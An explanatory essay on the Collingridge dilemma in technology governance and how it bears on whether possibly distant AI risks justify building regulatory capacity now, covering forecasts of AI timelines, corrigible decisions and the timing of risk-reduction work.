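# The Collingridge dilemma and whether distant AI risks justify early regulation

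## The dilemma and the question it raises about distant AI risks

The Collingridge dilemma in technology governance is that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms at that stage to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in England, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and writers on emerging technologies have returned to it ever since.

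In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the dilemma bears on when to regulate. Some people expect the gravest dangers from AI to be decades off, if they come at all, and conclude that regulating now would be premature. Others share that expectation but conclude that governments should start now, because they are slow and can use the time to prepare. The two camps often mean different things by "regulation", which makes them seem to disagree more than they do.

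### The two halves of the dilemma

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has, or will have, such effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge wrote that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time anyone can see those consequences, "control has become costly and slow." Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, treats this passage as the summary of the argument.

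Early in a technology's development, nobody yet knows enough to say which controls it needs, which is called the *knowledge problem*. The *control problem* comes later, when the harms are clear but changing the technology is expensive and people resist the change.

Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 almost everything about its design and use was still undecided, but no one could foresee the air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, recalls that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor vehicles in 1906 and thought the chief one was the dust they threw up, so a diligent regulator at the time would have written rules about dust. The damage is now well known, and transport produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, but changing how a country drives is a huge undertaking.

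The control problem stems from *entrenchment*, the process by which investment, habits, linked technologies and interests make a technology hard to change. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, and people adapt to them too. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson describes how constituencies gradually form around a technology and develop an interest in keeping it going.

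Stated this starkly, the dilemma holds only if every technology is either too new to predict or too old to change, and Croy objects that most technologies fall somewhere in between. The electric car was new in some ways in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Predictability is a matter of degree, so what matters in each case is how much people can predict and which decisions those predictions can support. Collingridge himself believed that some control was possible, and he recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken.

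The dilemma is often confused with two related ideas. The *pacing problem* is that technology often advances faster than laws and legal institutions can adapt. The dilemma is a different problem, although Adam Thierer, a policy writer who favours letting innovators proceed without prior permission, calls it a restatement of the pacing problem in an essay for Technology Liberation Front (2018). A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1906 it would still have legislated about the dust raised by cars, because it could not have foreseen their more serious harms. The *precautionary principle*, in its most extreme form, forbids any action that might endanger the public until whoever proposes it has proved it safe. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that the European Union (EU) uses a softer version, which weighs the downsides of regulating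 against those of failing to regulate.

### Prescriptive rules and regulatory capacity

AI regulation can impose rules on developers, or it can equip a government to decide what, if anything, developers should do. A *prescriptive rule* is a binding requirement or prohibition on developers. Winter and Bullock's two examples are a law prohibiting AI research and a licensing regime modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, under which companies could develop only systems they had already proved safe.

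*Regulatory capacity* is the staff, expertise, information, legal powers and procedures that let a government judge a risk and act on it. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to Bullock (2026), it has had early successes and has ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Another example is a government hiring reform that makes it easier for agencies to recruit and keep AI specialists.

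Reporting duties are hard to classify as either rules or capacity building. California and New York have laws that make the developers of the most advanced models publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks. These laws look like rules because they bind companies, but Bullock counts transparency mandates, reporting requirements and whistleblower protections as ways of building capacity, because they give the government information without significantly hindering innovation. That seems right as long as the burden stays light. A reporting duty heavy enough to change what a company builds is effectively a prescriptive rule. Legislators also combine both kinds of measure in one package. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the proposals that California unveiled in November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for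 AI labs. A shutdown constrains a developer directly, while a monitor may also gather information that a government can use later.

The knowledge problem makes it much harder to write prescriptive rules than to build the capacity to study risks. A legislator needs a fairly exact idea of a harm to write a good prohibition, but only a suspicion of it to hire people who can study it. Their work then provides some of the knowledge needed to write the prohibition. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the first objective of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and deliberate about risks, and sets out 15 regulatory goals to that end. It also warns against demanding too much evidence before acting, since opponents of regulation used appeals to evidence to delay it in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

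Not everyone sees capacity as neutral. Bullock concedes that a libertarian may see it as giving the government a tool and hoping that officials won't imagine problems to use it on. Building capacity also requires some guesswork about the future, though less than a prohibition does. Winter and Bullock say their advice rests on the predictions that AI may transform society and that, if it does, it will probably have military as well as civilian uses.

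### How distance became an argument against regulating

The best-known version of the argument from distance began as a remark about research. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overpopulation there might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) reproduces a longer extract, in which Ng added that "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

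Ng was explaining a choice of research topic and did not discuss law. A year later, he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference and said he did not object to people starting committees to study the danger, though he did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). Taken literally, that position allows for a fair amount of regulatory capacity.

The argument for "no regulation yet" adds some further steps to the Mars comparison. If the danger is far off, the AI systems that will cause it do not exist yet, and nobody can say how they will work. Rules written now would probably miss the real harms, just as rules about dust would have missed those of the car. Waiting does little harm, because there will be time to legislate once the danger becomes clearer. This argument applies the knowledge problem to distant risks, and some governments have acted as if they accepted it. Chesterman observed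 in 2023 that no major jurisdiction had backed a ban on research into general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or for fear of driving the research elsewhere. More recently, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades and hold that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

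Ng's own recent statements don't rely on the risk being distant. In September 2026 he called warnings of human extinction science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. The Mars comparison allows that overpopulation there might one day be a real problem. Calling extinction warnings science fiction doesn't concede that the danger will ever be real, and the charge about motives doesn't depend on any date. Someone who believed that very capable AI was two years away could still make this newer objection, but couldn't use the Mars comparison.

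The control problem supports the opposite inference from the same distant danger. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The time between deciding to build capacity and having capacity that works is its *lead time*. A government with decades to prepare can build capacity cheaply and in small steps, while one that has run out of time must improvise. Their essay, however, assumes a real possibility within ten years of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and Bullock's later summary extends this to about 15. Applying their reasoning to a danger 40 years away would need a separate argument.

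The Mars comparison also assumes that no industry is growing up whose interests will later stand in the way of control. That is true of Mars, where nobody lives, but AI already has such an industry. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim and colleagues report. By an early stage, Collingridge meant early in the life of the technology, however far off the harm may be. A danger can be decades away while entrenchment is well advanced, and in that case waiting brings more knowledge but less control. Someone on Ng's side can answer that the systems that eventually prove dangerous may have little in common with today's products, so the entrenchment of today's products would matter less. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the present industry would carry over to those systems.

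### Where the forecasts stand

Both inferences concern what follows if the risk is distant, so a reader can assess them without believing that it is. (The chance that AI arrives earlier than expected is also a reason to act, but it doesn't depend on the risk being distant.) Whether the risk is distant is a question for forecasters, whose predicted dates are decades apart as of late 2026.

An *AI timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Some of the shortest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team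 of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, the author who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The biggest cause of the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance for November 2026 even under their most aggressive model. The new forecast warrants some caution because it moved so far on a report about one company, especially since METR would not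 have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. But other evidence in the update points to similar dates. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported gains in labour gives mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%.

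The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much longer estimate. The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction, in April and May 2026. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system with two properties:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
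- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives, very roughly, a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Even on this estimate, a lawmaker who treats AGI as certain to be decades away is ignoring about a one-in-five chance that it arrives sooner.

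There is reason to think the long estimate is too long. The panel answered months before the METR report. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours on 8 May, while the poll was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take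 several years.

Those forecasting errors mostly concern what AI can do. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades, which refers to the time people and firms need to put a technology to use. A mathematical proof is weak evidence about how long that takes.

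Anyone who calls AI risk "distant" should therefore specify which event they mean. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when an AI system gains some ability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last is the most extreme form of the control problem, and no poll about AGI measures it. Lesser harms have their own timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Such an event would not require AGI, so someone who expects AGI around 2050 can still expect serious harm well before then.

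## Collingridge's own answer: decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge held that people deciding about a young technology cannot foresee its effects, so they should prefer options whose mistakes they can find and fix. He recommended this instead of better forecasting or early prohibition. His answer to the dilemma doesn't depend on settling when AI might become dangerous, a question on which forecasters disagree by decades.

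Many people who cite the dilemma leave out Collingridge's own answer to it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation, a field concerned with making research accountable to society, often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. The American Academy of Actuaries calls the precautionary principle "a suitable antidote" to the dilemma, while noting that the principle can limit or even prohibit trial-and-error experimentation, the method Collingridge wanted to protect.

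### Deciding under ignorance

In the usual theory of rational choice, people list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a probability and a value, and pick the option with the highest expected value. Collingridge thought this was hopeless early in a technology's life, because nobody can write the list. A list made for the car in 1908 would have left out leaded petrol. Collingridge called this deciding under *ignorance*, as opposed to risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

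This idea came from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that no amount of evidence can prove a theory true, and that science advances because researchers test their theories and drop the ones that fail. Collingridge took the same view of decisions. Nobody can fully justify a decision about a new technology beforehand, but people can arrange to find out soon if it was wrong. He opposed what he called the "justificationist" model, which counts a decision as rational only if someone can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling add that this model creates strong pressure to play down uncertainty.

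Collingridge probably rejected probability more completely than he needed to. Economists can use ordinary probability theory to put a value on the chance to change course later, and planners usually have some idea which outcomes are likelier. But his advice doesn't require abandoning probability, and it is most useful when the probabilities are little more than guesses.

### What makes a decision easy to correct

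A *corrigible decision* is one whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and whose bad effects are small and easy to remove. (The word has a different meaning in AI safety, where it usually describes an AI system that accepts correction.) If a city marks out a bus lane with paint and cones, it will know within weeks whether the lane works, and it can remove the lane over a weekend. If it digs a bus tunnel instead, it may wait ten years to find out whether the tunnel works, and by then it can do little to correct a mistake.

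*Control cost* is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. One of Collingridge's case studies was system-built high-rise housing, which builders assemble from factory-made parts. If a tower proves unsafe, the remedy may be to rehouse hundreds of people and pull it down, whereas a builder can repair a street of small houses one at a time. When nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money.

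*Flexibility* means keeping options open. The operators of an electricity system with many small generators can replace one type with another as they learn. If the system has a few very large power stations, the operators depend on those stations and the specialised infrastructure that serves them. However, small generators lack the economies of scale of large stations.

*Insensitivity to error* means that choosing wrongly makes "little difference to the final pay-off", as Collingridge put it. People notice the mistake and soon fix it, and the wrong option costs little more than the right one would have. A hospital that stockpiles masks for an epidemic that never comes can use them the following winter, but if it builds a new wing, it has to maintain an empty building.

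These criteria overlap. Collingridge regarded making decisions easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping options open as three equivalent descriptions of the same approach. He also admitted that flexibility is generally expensive. (Confusingly, in the passage where he admits this, which Croy quotes, "control costs" seems to mean the price of buying flexibility rather than the price of a remedy.)

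### The hedging circle

Planners can lock themselves into an inflexible technology while believing they are being careful. Collingridge described one such trap in energy forecasting, which he called the *hedging circle*. Suppose, for example, that a country uses 100 units of electricity a year, and its forecasters think it will need between 110 and 150 in ten years.

1. The country relies on large power stations that take ten years to build, so its planners must commit themselves now.
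2. The planners compare the two mistakes they could make. Too many stations would waste money, but too few would cause blackouts. They build for 150, just in case.
3. The stations are expensive to build but cheap to run, so the utility sells the extra electricity at a low price. Households buy electric heaters, and demand rises to 140.
4. The high forecast now looks accurate, and the next planners expect demand to keep growing at the same rate.
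5. Because the money went into large stations, the country has done little to develop insulation or small generators. It still has no quick way to fix a shortage, so the next planners have the same reason to overbuild.

Demand reached 140 partly because the country built for 150. If it had built for 120 and insulated its houses, it might have needed only 115, but no one can observe that outcome. The fear of blackouts forces planners to guess ten years ahead because generators take so long to build. If planners could add them within a year, they could wait to see whether demand grew.

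An analysis of past British energy scenarios in New Energy World found that those designed to minimise cost systematically missed what happened, and that only one set of scenarios had included demand as low as today's. This fits Collingridge's claim that planners tend to assume high demand, but it also shows that demand doesn't always rise to meet their assumptions.

### How technologies become hard to control

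Collingridge saw entrenchment as the main obstacle to changing a mature technology, but he identified others, including competition between companies, countries or blocs. When every competitor assumes that a particular technology will dominate, they all work to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. A company that doubts this assumption may still feel unable to act on its doubts, because its rivals would pull ahead if those doubts proved wrong.

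Another obstacle was the dogmatism of experts. Collingridge thought technical experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. He also worried about fields dominated by a few people. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge did not expect experts to be neutral, and he saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a policy, provided others had the money and information to challenge them. Secrecy rules and unequal funding often prevent such challenges.

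Scale also makes technologies hard to correct. Collingridge looked for four warning signs:

- a long lead time, which here means the time between deciding to build something and having it in use
- a large unit size
- heavy capital costs
- dependence on specialised infrastructure

Besides high-rise housing, he applied them to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. A long lead time is harmful mainly because it slows learning. If engineers wait to learn from each plant before starting the next, and a plant takes ten years to build, they learn three lessons in 30 years, compared with 30 for a product that takes a year. Large units also make each lesson more expensive.

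Collingridge's remedy drew heavily on the work of the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 article "The Science of Muddling Through" defended *incrementalism*, the view that governments do better with small changes to existing policy than with comprehensive plans. Lindblom also wanted the affected groups to take part and keep adjusting to one another, because they notice mistakes that a central planner would miss. Small changes can still add up to a large one. Collingridge even said that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

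### Objections to the theory

Croy objects that Collingridge never shows that correctability is worthwhile. A developer has to decide how correctable to make a technology, which depends on how much monitoring will cost and how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. And when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable. Croy argues that if people really know nothing about the future, they might as well choose at random.

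Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. That seems right when the task is to rank options. A planner did not have to foresee smog to realise that a city built around motorways would be harder to rearrange than one served by buses. But the planner can't work out from a ranking how much extra to pay for the flexible option, so the objection still holds there. Croy proposes a weaker rule that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. This requires less foresight and would probably have satisfied Collingridge in many cases.

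Other critics say that Collingridge separates technology from society too sharply, as if engineers made a thing and society then tried to control it. Kiran, one of these critics, would have people from several disciplines settle what a technology is for "mid-stream", while it is still taking shape. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* similarly proposes that technologists and those who govern them interact early and often and keep testing the results. Collingridge replied to an earlier version of the criticism in 1985, saying that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. His work on competition and experts supports him. Frequent testing during development is one way of finding mistakes quickly, so in practice he and these critics would often recommend the same thing.

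The criticism that he doesn't say who should decide is harder to answer. Collingridge wanted affected groups to share power, and in 1992 he wrote that trial-and-error learning requires each of them to have a veto. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never explains how to determine who counts as affected, or how weaker groups could have influence. They add that later writers haven't solved this either. A veto would also let a group block the correction of a mistaken decision. Car makers with a veto over transport policy, for example, would presumably have used it to protect the car.

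Collingridge's incremental method also takes time, so it suits distant dangers much better than imminent ones. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that it fits poorly with problems such as climate change, which call for urgent, large-scale changes. The same applies to AI if the shortest forecasts are right. Suppose a government needs two years to introduce a policy, see how it works and revise it. It would have time for ten rounds of correction if the danger were 20 years away, but only one if the danger were two years away.

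### Whether large AI models fit his warning

The industry behind large AI models shows most of Collingridge's warning signs. A data centre for training the largest models costs billions of dollars and can take years to plan, build and connect to a power supply. A handful of companies design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips.

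The models themselves are much easier to change. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off within days, and the same chips can run a replacement. Garvey (2018), in *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests asking whether a technology is easy to recall, update or terminate. For a model that only its developer runs, the answer is mostly yes, although switching it off becomes more disruptive as customers come to rely on it. The answer is no if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall all the copies.

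Two further concerns are that companies and governments are racing to build more powerful models of broadly the same kind, and that many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that sell them. Garvey observed in 2018 that the rapid pace of AI research already discouraged strict precautions and left organisations too little time to respond to its social effects. A hedging circle could also develop, in which each company builds for the highest forecast of demand because it fears falling behind, then cuts prices to fill its data centres, and the extra use seems to confirm the forecast.

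AI presents a severe knowledge problem too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the issues that have been hardest to manage, and a general-purpose AI model fits that description. Its developer cannot list everything people will use it for, so it is hard to know which mistakes to look for.

Collingridge's warning therefore applies more to the industry than to any single model that a developer can switch off. The hardest parts of the industry to change are its power supplies, factories, investors and customers' habits. These could all outlast many generations of models, even though designs may well change and today's chips will wear out long before 2050. This weakens the reply that today's entrenchment will matter little if future AI systems are very different.

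### Applying the criteria to regulation

In his Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer writes that the dilemma contains "an implicit solution", which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young. He says many scholars favour the precautionary principle but prefer to call it "anticipatory" or "upstream" governance. This is a poor account of Collingridge, because choosing the right pre-emptive controls requires foresight that Collingridge thought nobody had.

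It is a fairer account of some people who cite him, including the actuaries. It fits Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) less clearly. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, they use the dilemma to defend the EU's AI Act but stress its adaptive parts, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision. The authorities can suspend a trial that reveals a serious risk, so a sandbox is easy to correct in Collingridge's sense. Amending the Act itself is much harder, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree.

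Thierer concludes that society will "muddle through", in Lindblom's phrase, as it has before. He shares more with Collingridge than his essay suggests. The Mercatus Center's *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* likewise praises "constant trial-and-error experimentation" as the way people adjust to major changes. Thierer and Collingridge disagree about whether people can always correct a technology later. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, quotes Thierer's definition of *permissionless innovation*, under which society allows new technologies by default and deals with any problems afterwards. Dotson objects that this shields innovation from political control. Collingridge would have added that "afterwards" may be too late, and that muddling through works only with technologies that people can still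 change.

But Thierer has a better argument, which follows Collingridge's own reasoning. Thierer (2022) complains of the "near-permanence of regulation" and prefers *soft law*, non-binding tools such as guidelines and voluntary standards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his earlier work in arguing that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. A rule can become entrenched just as a technology can. Companies invest in complying with it, officials build careers on enforcing it, and established firms may value it because it keeps out competitors. Anyone who accepts Collingridge's criteria for technologies should also apply them to laws.

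Garvey describes a method for measuring how democratically a society governs a technology. It consists of 20 questions, with each answer scored from 1 to 5 and the results added up. The table below uses the same scale for Collingridge's four criteria, with 5 as the best score. It compares a licensing regime, under which companies need approval before developing or releasing an advanced model, with a duty to report safety information and an institute that tests models but cannot block them. The scores in the table are rough judgments about typical designs.

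| Criterion | Licensing regime | Reporting duty | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2: accidents expose bad approvals, but nobody sees what a wrongly refused model would have done | 3: officials can tell whether the reports are useful, if they read them | 3: others can repeat the tests, but a missed danger may stay hidden |
| Low control cost | 2: licensed companies and officials have reasons to defend the regime | 4: officials can shorten or drop a form | 4: the government can redirect the staff |
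| Flexibility | 2: developers favour designs that the licensing rules anticipate | 4: developers can still build what they like | 5: developers stay free, and the government learns about more options |
| Insensitivity to error | 1: a wrong decision can block a valuable model or approve a dangerous one | 4: a useless report wastes some time | 3: a wasted budget is small, but false reassurance can be costly |

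These scores depend on how each measure is designed. A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would lower the control cost of a licensing regime. A reporting duty heavy enough to act as a prescriptive rule would score lower on flexibility. A testing institute could create its own Kehoe problem if everyone relied on its methods and nobody else had enough access to challenge them. Adding up the scores would be misleading because a good score for flexibility cannot make up for a catastrophic mistake.

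The table also leaves out how well each policy keeps the technology itself correctable, and a licence may do that best. Officials who wrongly stop a company from publishing a model's weights can allow it a year later, but nobody can take back published weights if the model proves dangerous. A testing institute might discover the danger in time but have no power to prevent publication. Collingridge's criteria therefore support cheap, adjustable measures in most cases, but binding rules for the few steps that nobody can reverse. A licence limited to those steps would be easier to correct than one for AI development in general, though officials would still need the expertise to tell which models are too dangerous to publish.

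## The argument that distance favours building capacity early

A distant danger can require work today because preparing for it takes time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng's Mars comparison by arguing that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

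The asteroid is a convenient example because the astronomers would know what was coming and when, so Collingridge's knowledge problem would hardly arise. Nobody knows that much about AI. People who argue from distance therefore tend to recommend regulatory capacity, which a government can build without knowing exactly what it will face. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may one day pose dangers that call for government action.
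2. Nobody yet knows enough about those dangers to write good prescriptive rules against them.
3. Governments cannot respond well without regulatory capacity, which takes years to build.
4. Clear warning of the danger may come too late to start building it.
5. Some useful options become more expensive, or disappear, while governments wait.
6. Some kinds of capacity would help against many different dangers and cost little to build and keep.
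7. Governments should therefore start building those kinds of capacity now, even if the danger is probably decades away.

Someone who regards dangerous AI as science fiction will reject the argument at its first step. Opponents of early regulation usually accept that nobody knows enough to write good rules, since their own case depends on it, but they dispute the rest of the argument.

Much of the argument depends on the premise about late warning. If a government knew that the danger was 40 years away and that capacity took ten years to build, it could wait 30 years and still be ready. Slow preparation is a reason to start now only if the danger might come sooner than expected or if starting early brings some extra benefit. Besides the slowness of institutions, defenders point out that opposing interests are weaker before an industry matures, that early choices shape later ones, and that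 some learning can only happen in sequence. These considerations don't all grow stronger as the danger gets further away.

### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked when work on preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes does the most good. The danger he had in mind looked distant. In a recent survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050.

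One consideration, which Ord called *nearsightedness*, favoured waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spent ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might find that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

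Four considerations favoured an early start:

- *Course setting* is changing the direction of a larger effort, which does more good the sooner it happens.
- *Self-improvement* is gaining skills, influence or efficiency that last and need little upkeep.
- *Growth* is work that produces more workers or money later. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that people must complete in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

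Ord guessed that early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as it would be otherwise. He advised people to build general-purpose resources first and leave research on specific risks until later, except for some early work to find out whether a risk was credible and to attract other researchers.

He was advising people who wanted to reduce these risks, but his reasoning applies fairly well to governments too. A prescriptive rule is like specific research, because both are wasted if the people behind them misjudge the danger. Regulatory capacity is closer to a general-purpose resource, but not all of it meets his condition of needing little upkeep. A law that lets agencies hire AI specialists quickly costs almost nothing to keep. A testing institute must pay its staff every year and retrain them as models change. If the danger is 40 years away, an institute that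 costs $100 million a year will have spent $4 billion by the time it arrives, and few of its original tests will still be useful. For a distant danger, lasting legal powers and procedures look like a better investment than a large standing staff, unless the staff do enough good in the meantime to justify their cost.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that Ord had left out a reason to work on dangers that might come soon. If AI arrives late, many other people will have had time to work on its risks, so one more person's effort adds less. Cotton-Barratt compared work on AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years from then (L, for later). He assumed that the chance of solving either problem rises with the logarithm of the total effort, which makes each extra unit of work less valuable as the total grows. The relative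 value of the two kinds of work is then:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total effort the problem will receive. By the median estimates of a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the later problem would receive ten times the effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on early arrival, though less likely, was about three times as valuable.

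Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today means 1% more at every later date. Under that assumption, work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. The inputs were rough, and estimates of the ratio of total effort alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. He concluded that work aimed at late AI is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work. A government can get that benefit by training specialists who go on to train others, but usually not by just completing a task early.

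### How long institutions take to build

The slowness of government is the least controversial part of the argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some institutions also struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research. Hiring is a large part of the difficulty. Winter and Bullock note that private companies can pay AI specialists orders of magnitude more than governments do, and that US government hiring is slow and outdated.

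A late start can also make the eventual rules worse. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone, 2021) warned that without public monitoring, governments would know less and less about AI compared with companies. New systems would then surprise policymakers, who would respond with rushed, badly informed laws. The paper proposed that governments measure AI's abilities and effects, and track who controls the talent, data and computing power behind it, so that they would know whom to regulate.

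The slowness of institutions can also support a stricter conclusion. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) argues that governments probably cannot quickly build the expertise to test AI systems reliably, so developers of the most advanced systems should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks acceptable. This binding rule would partly substitute for the missing capacity, but government would still need people who could judge whether a developer's demonstration was any good.

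Slow institutions are a reason to start building capacity now mainly because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If the date were known, a more distant danger would weaken this reason, since a government could postpone the work until only the necessary lead time remained.

### What an uncertain date adds

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that people should plan for a wide range of AI timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three years to a hundred years away. Some forecasters with very different medians also have wide, overlapping ranges, so they disagree partly because they are describing different parts of similar probability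 distributions.

Ord warned policymakers against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't erupt, even though it probably won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which Ord thinks probably won't happen until the events are almost upon us, when only the bluntest responses will remain. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, and he again criticised treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

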